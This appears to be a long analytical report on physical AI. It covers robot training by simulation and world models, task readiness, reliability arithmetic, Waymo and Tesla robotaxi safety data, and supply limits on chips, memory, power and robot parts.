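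Errors also grow over time. If the error in a predicted position grows by 5% per step, it will be almost five times as large after 32 steps and 130 times as large after 100. SuperMimic limits the problem by predicting only 32 steps at a time, or 0.64 seconds, and using a separate network to estimate the reward beyond that. This suits walking, where the robot can keep correcting its balance, better than tasks where a mistake, such as knocking over a glass of water, can't be undone with the next movement.

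Finally, random attempts at handling objects rarely succeed, so reinforcement learning has few successes to learn from. In a 2017 experiment that Understanding AI describes, a simulated robot could not learn to hammer a nail when it earned points only for finishing. It learned in 50 hours when it earned points for each stage, though its grip was awkward. Given 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and used the hammer better.

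### Simulators that learn from video

World models can learn from video how a shirt moves, so engineers don't have to write down its physics. NVIDIA's DreamDojo trained on 44,000 hours of first-person video, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*. Such video doesn't record motor commands, so the model infers what action caused each change in the picture. Further training then connects these inferred actions to a particular robot's motors.

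A person can steer a simulated robot in DreamDojo, and developers can test a controller there without setting up objects for hundreds of real trials. But the model may show a grasp succeeding when a real object would slip. Generating images with a learned simulator is also slow. DreamDojo's real-time version produces 10 frames a second and stays stable for just over a minute, so one copy collects experience no faster than a real robot.

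NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 can switch between tasks because it treats movements as part of the video. A set of numbers between each pair of consecutive frames describes the movement connecting them. If developers supply the movements, the model predicts the frames and works as a simulator. If they supply the frames, it fills in the movements, which could turn ordinary video into training data. If they supply only the current images and an instruction, it generates both frames and movements and can control a robot. A model used in this last way is called a *world action model*.

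To build such a controller, NVIDIA trained a version of Cosmos 3 on DROID, a public dataset with 350 hours of robot-arm recordings. The model plans 32 movements at a time, about two seconds' worth, and saves time by not turning its predicted frames into visible images. *Cosmos 3* reports that it ranked first on three robot leaderboards, including RoboArena, which compares models on real robots. A ranking does not measure how often a model succeeds.

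Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, uses a world model for planning. It learned from over a million hours of internet video and predicts a compressed description of the next scene rather than every pixel. Meta then trained a version called V-JEPA 2-AC on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. To move a cup, the system predicts the results of many possible movements and chooses the one that should come closest to a picture of the goal. Meta reported success rates of 65–80% for picking up and placing unfamiliar objects.

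| System | Source of experience | Compute | Result on real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's cube hand (2019) | physics simulation | 8.6 × 10^20 FLOP | full scramble in 2 of 10 trials |
| Humanoid walking (2025) | physics simulation | 15 minutes on one RTX 4090, roughly 10^17 FLOP at peak speed | walking on two kinds of humanoid |
| MolmoBot (2026) | physics simulation | 6,500 A100-hours to produce the data | 79% success at pick-and-place |
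| V-JEPA 2-AC (2025) | internet video and robot recordings | 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 65–80% success at pick-and-place |

The success rates come from tests with different objects and rooms, so they don't show whether MolmoBot or V-JEPA 2-AC is better. The compute comparison is still useful because the differences are so large. V-JEPA 2-AC used more than 100,000 times as much compute as the walking controller, mostly to learn from video how the world looks and changes.

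### How far GPU trends carry over

Training a robot to walk in simulation already takes only minutes, so faster GPUs alone will do little more for walking. They should help more with rigid objects, where simulated data gets cheaper as computing does. At MolmoBot's rate, producing 100,000 years of data, the amount in Goldberg's comparison with language models, would take about a billion GPU-hours. That is 115,000 A100s running for a year, at a cost of roughly $2 billion to $4 billion. The largest AI companies could afford this today, so the number of GPUs isn't what limits them.

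The more likely obstacle is that most of those years would show a robot picking up rigid objects. According to The Letter Two's *Ai2 Rethinks Robotics Training With a Simulation-First Approach to Physical AI* (2026), Ai2 argues that "the bottleneck moves from manually collecting data to designing better virtual worlds" and that computing power can help with the design. Google already uses Gemini 4 Argon for this. But in Ai2's own experiments, adding rooms and types of object did little to improve the real robot's performance, so it is unclear what a better virtual world would contain.

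Ranjay Krishna, who helped lead the MolmoBot project, and Deepak Pathak, Skild's chief executive, think enough variety in simulation can overcome its inaccuracies, but most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed were less optimistic. The evidence supports Krishna and Pathak on walking and on simple tasks with rigid objects. However, a wider range of friction values cannot make up for a simulator that doesn't model how cloth folds.

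World models are the most plausible way for further GPU progress to help with those harder tasks, because they can use large amounts of compute and learn from existing video. But they still need some robot data, and their best real-world success rates so far are for picking things up and putting them down.

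## What can robots do outside the laboratory?

Driverless taxis carry paying passengers, robot arms pick goods in warehouses, and underwater robots inspect pipelines. Most other jobs that involve handling objects, from cooking to assembling furniture, remain laboratory projects. Robots still struggle with unfamiliar objects and places, and those that perform well in videos often fail too frequently to work unsupervised.

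### Five grades of readiness

In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) graded 14 tasks for Epoch AI in February 2026. They chose tasks that have economic value, use skills likely to help with other jobs, and have enough public demonstrations or deployments to judge. For each, they considered the best robot of any shape, but left out robots that follow a script or have a human operator. Their evidence comes from companies' videos and reports, research papers, and interviews with roboticists; they ran no tests themselves.

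| Grade | What it means | Tasks in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | robots have shown only fragments of the task | assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | robots have shown separate skills, under severe constraints | connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | most of the skills work fairly reliably in controlled settings | sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
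| Pilot deployment | real use in a limited area or role | carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | commercial use with proven economic value | picking items in a warehouse, navigating underwater |

The grades depend heavily on how Epoch defined each task. The battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. But Epoch's cable task is to wire the inside of a desktop computer, which no robot had attempted, so CATL's factory robots did not raise the grade.

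### Results by task

Navigation was the most mature area. Wheeled robots deliver meals for Uber Eats in parts of Japan at about 7 kilometers an hour, and mines use thousands of self-driving trucks. Small errors matter less in navigation than in handling objects, since a robot can cross a room 10 centimeters off course but can't pick up a glass if its reach is off by that much. Success rates are hard to find. Rivière and Denain inferred from several organizations' years of use that underwater robots are well over 99% reliable.

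In warehouse picking, Amazon's Vulcan arm handles items from books to bags of candy at close to human speed. It works in an area without people and calls for help with items it cannot manage. Roboticists told Epoch that such systems are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. MolmoBot succeeded only 79% of the time, but it was working in ordinary rooms it had never seen.

The best evidence for package sorting was an uncut one-hour video from Figure, in which a humanoid turned packages so that a scanner could read their barcodes. It worked at about a quarter of the speed of an average worker, with a claimed accuracy of 95%. In November 2026, a 96% success rate was reported for humanoids sorting car parts in a real workplace, at Mercedes-Benz. At that rate, a robot that handled a part every ten seconds would make about 14 mistakes an hour.

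Robots can insert cables when the port is easy to reach. In one research paper, a robot succeeded every time with four kinds of rigid connector, but took 27 seconds for each. Flexible cables are harder because they twist and sag. Other precise insertions were slow and unreliable. Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key at about a fifth of human speed, and the company's success rate averaged about 52% across a set of similarly difficult tasks.

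Robots had barely begun to assemble furniture. To meet Epoch's standard, a robot had to assemble an unfamiliar IKEA dressing table in no more than four times the time a person needs. In the closest attempt, a robot in Berkeley positioned one type of plank while a person put in all the screws.

Laundry is the task whose assessment depends most on how the task is defined. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success with T-shirts and shorts but 75% with harder items such as jeans, which took its robot at least ten times as long as a person. DYNA Robotics reported that its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with 99.4% success and no human help, at 60% of human speed. DYNA then folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. Towels and napkins are uniform, so Epoch did not count this as deployment for laundry in general. Two months after Epoch's assessment, Generalist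 released a video of GEN-1 folding 86 T-shirts without a failure.

Nearly all these success rates come from the companies that built the robots. Stanford's 2026 AI Index used a broader measure and found that robots fail roughly 88% of household tasks (Ticong, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*). Both kinds of figure can be right, because companies tend to publish results for tasks their robots have practiced, and an average over many tasks depends on which ones it includes.

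Independent testing is expensive and therefore scarce, and its results can be unreliable. RoboArena, the leaderboard on which NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 ranked first, relies on volunteers who compare pairs of models. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams often failed to complete the comparisons they had agreed to do. That could distort the rankings if teams dropped the comparisons they were losing.

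### Transfer and speed

Rivière and Denain conclude that poor transfer holds back deployment more than slow movement does. Robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but they can work longer. A robot working 20 hours a day at two-fifths of human speed does as much as a person does in an eight-hour shift. Speed matters even less in a home, because the robot can fold laundry while its owner is out.

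Working longer hours doesn't make a robot useful if it fails whenever something changes. A warehouse operator can design the building around the robot, but a home keeps changing as the family buys new pans and moves the furniture. Even in a factory, a robot that can do only one fixed task competes with conventional machines, which usually do it better.

The most encouraging results on transfer to new settings come from Physical Intelligence. The company trained its π0.5 model on data from about 104 homes. The model then tidied bedrooms in homes it had not seen almost as well as a model trained in those same homes, though it often needed more than one try. The newer π0.7 still succeeds less often on new tasks than on familiar ones.

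Larger general models may help robots. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) reports that the household-robot startup Sunday says the best approach is to train a bigger model first and then tune it with a small amount of high-quality data. Anthropic tested whether general models could supervise a vision-language-action model (VLA) and reject movements that were likely to fail. Even with the best supervisors, the combination did slightly worse than the VLA alone, but the strongest models helped with tasks the VLA could not do by itself.

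Epoch's conclusion fits the simpler tasks well, since picking and towel folding became commercial work once companies kept the setting and the range of objects fixed. It fits the harder tasks less well, because a robot that succeeds about half the time on tasks it has practiced isn't ready for deployment, even if the setting and objects stay the same.

### Why 99% is often too low

Suppose a task has n steps, the robot succeeds at each with probability p, and any failure ruins the task. The chance of finishing is then p^n. A robot that is 99% reliable on each of 50 steps completes the task only 61% of the time (0.99^50).

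| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

To finish 99% of 50-step tasks, a robot can fail only about once in 5,000 steps. A robot that succeeds at 99% of individual steps fails 50 times as often, although an observer could hardly tell the two apart by watching a single step.

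A robot that can correct its mistakes does much better. If it notices nine out of ten failures and gets one more try each time, a step that works 99% of the time on each try ends in failure only 0.11% of the time. The success rate for a 50-step task rises from 61% to 95%, which is a good reason to train robots on examples of recovery. Retrying only helps when the mistake can be undone, so a robot can recover from dropping a sock but not from overcooking pasta.

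Errors accumulate over distance in driving. If a car needed human help once every 1,000 miles, an owner who drove 12,000 miles a year would take over about once a month, and could easily believe that the car drives itself. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026, and rides that quarter averaged 4.25 miles, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). If Waymo's taxis needed help as often as that car, about 1,500 rides a week, or 0.4%, would require it.

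Human drivers set a high standard. Waymo estimates that those in its areas are involved in 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about one every 265,000 miles. To match human drivers, the imaginary car would need to go about 27 times as far between errors if one in ten of its errors would injure someone without human help, and 265 times as far if every error would.

### Waymo

Waymo's history shows how long that improvement can take. Google started the project in 2009, and by 2017 Waymo claimed thousands of miles between human interventions. Yet it did not announce its first million miles without a human driver, with or without passengers, until February 2023 (Waymo, 2023).

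The total has since doubled about every five months, reaching 271.3 million miles by June 2026. In September Waymo opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing the number of cities to 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Growth in California has slowed, though. Hubbard's figures from the state regulator show 50% more rides in September 2026 than a year earlier, but 3% fewer in the third quarter than in the second. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months, until late July.

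Waymo compares its crashes through June 2026 with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, and it publishes a list of them so that others can repeat the work. The largest uncertainty in the injury figure is how many crashes by human drivers go unreported. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police and raises the human rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. The human rates leave out freeways, so the comparison provides little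 evidence about driving at high speed.

The 95% figure is less certain than it looks because it depends on very few events. Waymo's cars were in about three serious crashes, while human drivers would have been in about 58. From chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. An earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Deaths are even rarer, averaging a little over one per 100 million miles for American drivers, so Waymo will need far more driving for a precise comparison of death rates.

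Waymo's recent growth seems to come from adding cars and cities rather than from safer driving. Waymo reported the same 82% reduction in injury crashes in an earlier update, at about 170 million miles, so the system was good enough to expand well before it became common.

Waymo's cars also get human help. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in the third quarter, about one every 200 miles or 4 for every 100 rides. These cars can stop and wait for advice, much as Vulcan can call for a worker, so many of their failures cause a delay of a few minutes rather than a crash. Waymo's service is commercial, but its cars drove 47.9% of their California miles that quarter without a passenger.

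### Tesla

Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that the driver must supervise. It also runs a robotaxi service, which began in Austin in 2025 with a safety monitor in each car. *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that the cars had nine crashes in about 500,000 miles between July and November that year.

Tesla began removing the human monitors from its robotaxis on January 22, 2026. By the end of September, its driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles and had 24 crashes. These figures come from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a Tesla critic's newsletter that draws on federal crash reports. The rate fell from about 18 crashes per million miles with monitors to 12 without them. Waymo had 6 collisions per million miles in California in the third quarter, but the cities and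 reporting rules differ.

Neither Tesla figure shows that its robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers. Jacobs compares Tesla's crashes with a human rate of about one per 200,000 miles, adjusted for unreported crashes. Waymo has a collision every 166,000 miles, so by that measure even it would be slightly worse than a human driver, although it has far fewer injuries. Robotaxi companies report many minor bumps that a person would never mention to the police.

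Two million miles is also too few to show that Tesla is safe. Human drivers in Waymo's areas would average only 0.4 serious-injury crashes over that distance. Tesla would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower than theirs.

Tesla differs most clearly from Waymo in how people help its robotaxis. Motorhead found five Tesla crashes in which a person was driving the robotaxi remotely, three of them after the monitors began to leave. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue on its own. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes a crash with a remote driver. Tesla's system therefore appears to need more direct human control when it gets stuck.

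Tesla's purpose-built taxi, the Cybercab, crashed eight times in the two months after its launch, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four of the crashes happened during driverless taxi service, at no more than about 8 kilometers an hour. The two crashes with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver aboard.

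Supervised cars have had more serious accidents. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more fatal US crashes in which records list one of Tesla's driving systems as active. Federal records are heavily redacted, so it is hard to tell what part the software played.

### The pace of digital and physical AI

Digital AI has improved much faster than Tesla's driving software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared time horizons, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, in nine benchmarks and in driving. For driving, METR used the average time k between disengagements, when the human takes over or the system switches off. If disengagements are equally likely at every moment, the chance of driving for a time t without one is e^(−t/k). That chance falls to one half at

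t = k ln 2 ≈ 0.69k.

The horizon for FSD doubled about every 20 months, while horizons for software and reasoning doubled every 2 to 6 months. A model on a four-month doubling improved 32-fold in the time FSD took to double. The 27- to 265-fold improvement in the earlier example would take 8 to 13 years at FSD's rate and less than three years at the four-month rate.

The gap has probably widened since. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon for largely software tasks now doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

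| Domain | 50% time horizon | Doubling time | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, November 2026 | up to 27 hours | 3.6 months | METR |
| Software and reasoning, 2025 | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months | METR, mostly from public benchmarks |
| Using a computer through its screen, 2025 | 40–100 times shorter | similar | METR, from public benchmarks |
| Tesla FSD, 2025 | not comparable | about 20 months | METR, from drivers' reports |

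Driving is the only part of the 2025 comparison that comes from real-world use, and its data are weak. A website compiles them from surveys and two tracking apps. Drivers may turn on Tesla's FSD only where they expect it to work, and may take over even when an accident is unlikely. METR thinks Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo does not publish the data needed to include it. One company's driving software does not represent all physical AI, especially not robot arms, which have different problems.

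The horizons for software are also very uncertain. METR (2026) estimates about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The tasks are also easier than most real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they are self-contained, have clear goals, and have answers a computer can check.

Digital AI also performs worse in practice than in tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting a METR-style curve to these four rates gives a time horizon of a little over two hours in October, about a twelfth of METR's highest figure. But the horizon was about 50 minutes in March, which implies a doubling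 time of roughly five months, four times as fast as FSD.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. Naam points out that from June to October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time rose much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Reliability may be improving more slowly than the figures for 50% completion imply.

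The most important difference between the two fields is how reliable a system must be. If errors were equally likely at every moment, a system with a 50% horizon of 27 hours could work for only about 23 minutes with 99% reliability, or a little over two minutes with 99.9%. This estimate is rough, because an AI agent tends to succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, since measuring one accurately would take many more tasks. Software agents are already useful at far lower reliability than a taxi needs, because a person can check their work or run them again before using the result.

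## What limits the supply of chips and robots?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is now the tightest limit on the supply of AI chips, and the shortage will probably last through 2027. Robot production is less constrained, since humanoid output could grow about 30-fold before it used up the world's supply of precision gears. AI may ease both limits, but it can speed up design and software far more easily than factory construction.

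### How an AI chip gets made

TSMC prints an accelerator's arithmetic units on a disc of silicon called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into dies. It makes about 90% of the world's leading-edge wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC then mounts the dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. It calls this advanced packaging process CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). TSMC makes a die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before shipping.

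The scarcest part sets the pace. If each product needs n_i units of part i, and suppliers make S_i units a year, yearly output can be at most

min(S_1/n_1, S_2/n_2, …).

Extra wafers are useless to NVIDIA without memory to go with them.

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's packaging capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. Epoch concludes that packaging and HBM, rather than logic, were the main limits on production. A designer that wanted more wafers could outbid phone makers for them, but hardly anyone else uses HBM or CoWoS packaging, so more of those had to come from new capacity.

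The shares alone are weak evidence of a shortage, because AI companies would buy most of the HBM even in a glut. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) provides stronger evidence. All three HBM makers are effectively sold out, and large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the lithography machines to equip them.

### From packaging to memory

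Until early 2025, packaging was a tighter constraint than memory. TSMC could package roughly 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, almost five times as many. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026) cites estimates from the market-research firm TrendForce that capacity will reach 120,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026 and that the shortfall will narrow from about 20% to 10% over the year. AI chips did not become easier to get as packaging expanded, because by then the supply of memory was limiting production.

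Each new chip needs more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than the last. NVIDIA's B300 has about twice as much as the H200. HBM remained scarce after US export controls shut Chinese buyers out of the market at the end of 2024, because the four American chip designers were soon using nearly everything the manufacturers could make.

Memory has therefore become the largest cost in an AI chip. *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (Somala, 2026) estimates that the four designers' spending on HBM rose from $12 billion in 2024 to $32 billion in 2025. Memory's share of component costs rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15% and logic stayed near 13%. The estimates come from financial filings and analysts' reports. If the cost of every other component were at the low or high end of the range Epoch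 AI considers plausible, memory's share could have been as high as 62% at the start or as low as 54% at the end, so the share very likely rose, but by an uncertain amount.

### Memory prices

Ordinary memory has become scarce too, because manufacturers prioritize HBM and other expensive products. IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026) reports that DRAM contract prices rose by about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third. Together, those increases would make DRAM about 2.5 times as expensive in six months. Many buyers probably paid less, since the DRAM industry's revenue rose only 24.5% in the third quarter. 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026) notes that long-term contracts cap the price of nearly half of all purchases.

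TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise more slowly from now on, but not to fall. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives quarterly forecasts for 2027 that add up to an increase of between 8% and 31% over the year. TrendForce also forecasts a price of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4, the type of memory that Rubin uses. At those prices, the 288 gigabytes on one Rubin chip would cost between $6,900 and $12,700.

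NVIDIA's customers have learned that some AI servers shipping from early 2027 will cost over 15% more, with the increase depending partly on how much memory the servers contain, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia customers have been notified of AI server price increases exceeding 15%*.

Rising memory prices could have an even larger effect on cloud companies' budgets. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projects that these companies' capital spending will rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, and that DRAM and flash storage will take 47% of the total in 2026 and 68% in 2027. For every $100 the companies spent in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026 and $297 in 2027. Memory would take $93 and then $202, leaving $105 and then $95 for everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment. Spending on everything else seems unlikely to fall while TSMC is expanding as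 fast as it can, so the 68% is probably too high. But the forecast is a good reason not to treat growth in AI spending as growth in computing, since part of the increase may only cover higher memory prices.

Chip designers can also respond by putting less memory on each chip. IT之家 reports that NVIDIA is considering HBM stacks of 8 layers instead of 12 for its planned Rubin Ultra. Each GPU would have a third less memory, so the same supply of DRAM would be enough for 50% more GPUs. The extra GPUs would add arithmetic speed. They would also add memory bandwidth, because a shorter stack delivers data about as fast as a taller one. But total memory would stay the same, so there would be no more room for the long conversations of AI agents. NVIDIA would also need 50% more logic dies and packaging.

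### The next limit on logic

Leading-edge wafers could be the next bottleneck. NVIDIA's Rubin and the newest chips from Google and AMD all use TSMC's 3-nanometer process, so AI will take a larger share of the most advanced capacity. TSMC is adding capacity, but slowly compared with demand. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said on an October 2026 earnings call that nearly 25 construction projects were under way, according to 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026). TSMC plans to invest a record $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. But the additional 3-nanometer factory it announced on the call will not start volume production until the first half of 2028, and an Arizona factory whose building is already finished will start in the third quarter of 2027.

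### Electricity and capital

In its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that data centers will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 in a scenario based on governments' stated policies, about twice as much as in 2025. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), AI facilities account for about 75% of the increase. The projection would be higher without shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment, which the IEA expects to last for years.

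The IEA's earlier report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) projects that AI data centers' electricity use will triple between 2025 and 2030, growing 25% a year. That would be a slowdown, since their use grew 50% in 2025. If chips also keep becoming 40% more efficient each year, computing in use would grow about 1.7-fold a year. But the world's 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Either growth in computing capacity is about to slow sharply, chips will improve faster than they have, or the IEA's projection is too low.

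Power takes longer to supply than chips do. High-end memory has a lead time of one to two years, transformers two to three, and gas turbines five, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article on the IEA's work. Manufacturers are cautious about building new factories for this equipment because the boom might end before the factories pay for themselves. Transmission lines can take three to five times as long to build as the data centers that need them, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026). In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more capacity than the grid can support, and the IEA expects some of it will never be built.

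Developers can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site, usually from natural gas. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas plants may serve data centers by 2030, a useful amount compared with today's 120 gigawatts of data-center capacity. But a data center without a grid connection needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand, in case a turbine fails, and gas turbines are scarce.

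Money could become a limit before electricity does. The largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects them to invest 75% more in 2026. The agency says data centers now cost too much for companies to fund from their own balance sheets, so the pace of construction depends on whether investors keep expecting good returns. A fall in share prices could slow growth within months, even if chips and power became easier to get.

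### How data centers make robot computers more expensive

A robot's computer needs an advanced logic chip and LPDDR memory, but not HBM or CoWoS, which limited the supply of AI chips in 2025. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor uses the Blackwell design, and TSMC makes the data-center versions of that design. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's LPDDR and HBM, and can choose which to produce. Megaobzor's *Дефицит оперативной памяти будет сохранен до конца 2026 года* (2026), citing TrendForce, reports that they keep moving capacity from mobile memory to server memory, where demand and profit margins are higher.

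This has already affected robot makers. In April 2026 a supplier told customers that NVIDIA was ending several older Jetson modules early because their LPDDR4 memory had become scarce and expensive, according to CNX Software's *NVIDIA phases out several Jetson modules due to high LPDDR4 RAM prices* (2026). In July NVIDIA raised the price of every Jetson module by between a third and 101%. The figures in the table are for orders of at least 1,000 and come from Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%*.

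| Module | Memory | Old price | New price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5000 | 128 GB | $2,999 | $4,999 | $2,000 |
| T4000 | 64 GB | $1,999 | $2,999 | $1,000 |
| AGX Orin | 64 GB | $1,599 | $2,999 | $1,400 |
| AGX Orin | 32 GB | $899 | $1,799 | $900 |
| Orin Nano | 8 GB | $299 | $399 | $100 |
| Orin Nano | 4 GB | $199 | $349 | $150 |

NVIDIA gave no reason for the price increases. Observers suspected memory costs, and the increases mostly fit that explanation. The T5000 has twice as much memory as the T4000, and its price rose by twice as much, about $16 per gigabyte for each. The larger AGX Orin's price also rose more than the smaller one's. The Orin Nano doesn't fit this pattern, so memory is probably not the whole explanation.

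NVIDIA's T3000 has a quarter of the T5000's memory. When NVIDIA announced it, the company said moving to it "helps reduce costs amid high memory prices". NVIDIA also released software that helps developers fit their programs into less memory. The humanoid makers UBTech and Agile Robots saved up to 15 gigabytes this way and switched from the 64-gigabyte AGX Orin to the 32-gigabyte version. At the new prices, that saves $1,200 per robot.

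How much this matters depends on the robot. Humanoids cost roughly $30,000 to $150,000, so an extra $2,000 adds 1–7% to the cost. The cheapest four-legged robots sell for about $1,600, a third of the price of a T5000. Their makers have to use much weaker computers, and cheap memory would help those robots more than it would help humanoids.

For now, robot makers have almost no influence on the memory market. If every humanoid built in 2025 had carried a T5000, together they would have needed about as much memory as 7,000 B300 chips. Ten million humanoids a year would need as much memory as 4.4 million B300s, and robots would then compete seriously with data centers for memory.

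### Robot production today

Companies built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). This Epoch AI study estimates production and recent growth for five types of robot.

| Type | Built in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
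| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuums | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If the trend in humanoid robot production continued, companies would build about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière think this trend is probably an anomaly. It starts from a few hundred robots, and most buyers want them for research or marketing, since few humanoids can do useful work. The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable because customers use them for inspection and security. Chinese manufacturers also sell them for over 90% less than Boston Dynamics, the American company that pioneered them.

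Making more robots requires more factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant produced its first trial cars 8 months after construction began, and Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China could take 6 to 9 months if money were no constraint. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more, although converting an existing car plant can take only 6 to 10 months.

One estimate of the space required is based on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory where the American company Agility aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year. The estimate assumes that actual output will be 60% of that target, or about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year, which is close to what car plants manage with cars. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would require 40,000 construction workers,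 and running them would require 40,000 to 120,000 staff. The car industry has built on this scale before, so space and labor are unlikely to be the main obstacle.

### Reducers

The scarcest part of a humanoid is the *reducer*, a set of gears between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force. Ignoring friction, a 100-to-1 reducer turns the joint at a hundredth of the motor's speed with a hundred times the turning force, which lets a small motor lift a leg. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, and their gears must be very precise because any looseness at the hip becomes a larger error at the foot.

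Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers of the necessary precision a year, and a typical humanoid needs six, mainly for weight-bearing joints such as those in the thighs. They also make about 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, and a typical humanoid needs four. Each supply would limit production to 500,000 humanoids a year. The supply of strain wave reducers, the compact kind used in wrists, would be enough for 1 million humanoids a year, torque sensors for 1.25 million, and servo motors for 4.5 million. Cameras and batteries are so plentiful that robots would hardly affect the market.

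The real ceiling is lower than 500,000, because reaching that number would take the whole world supply of reducers, which makers of industrial robot arms also need. More capable hands could lower it further. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators per hand, and Denain and Rivière estimate that such hands could triple the number of reducers in each robot. But warehouse work may not need them, and Physical Intelligence's robots do precise tasks with simple grippers.

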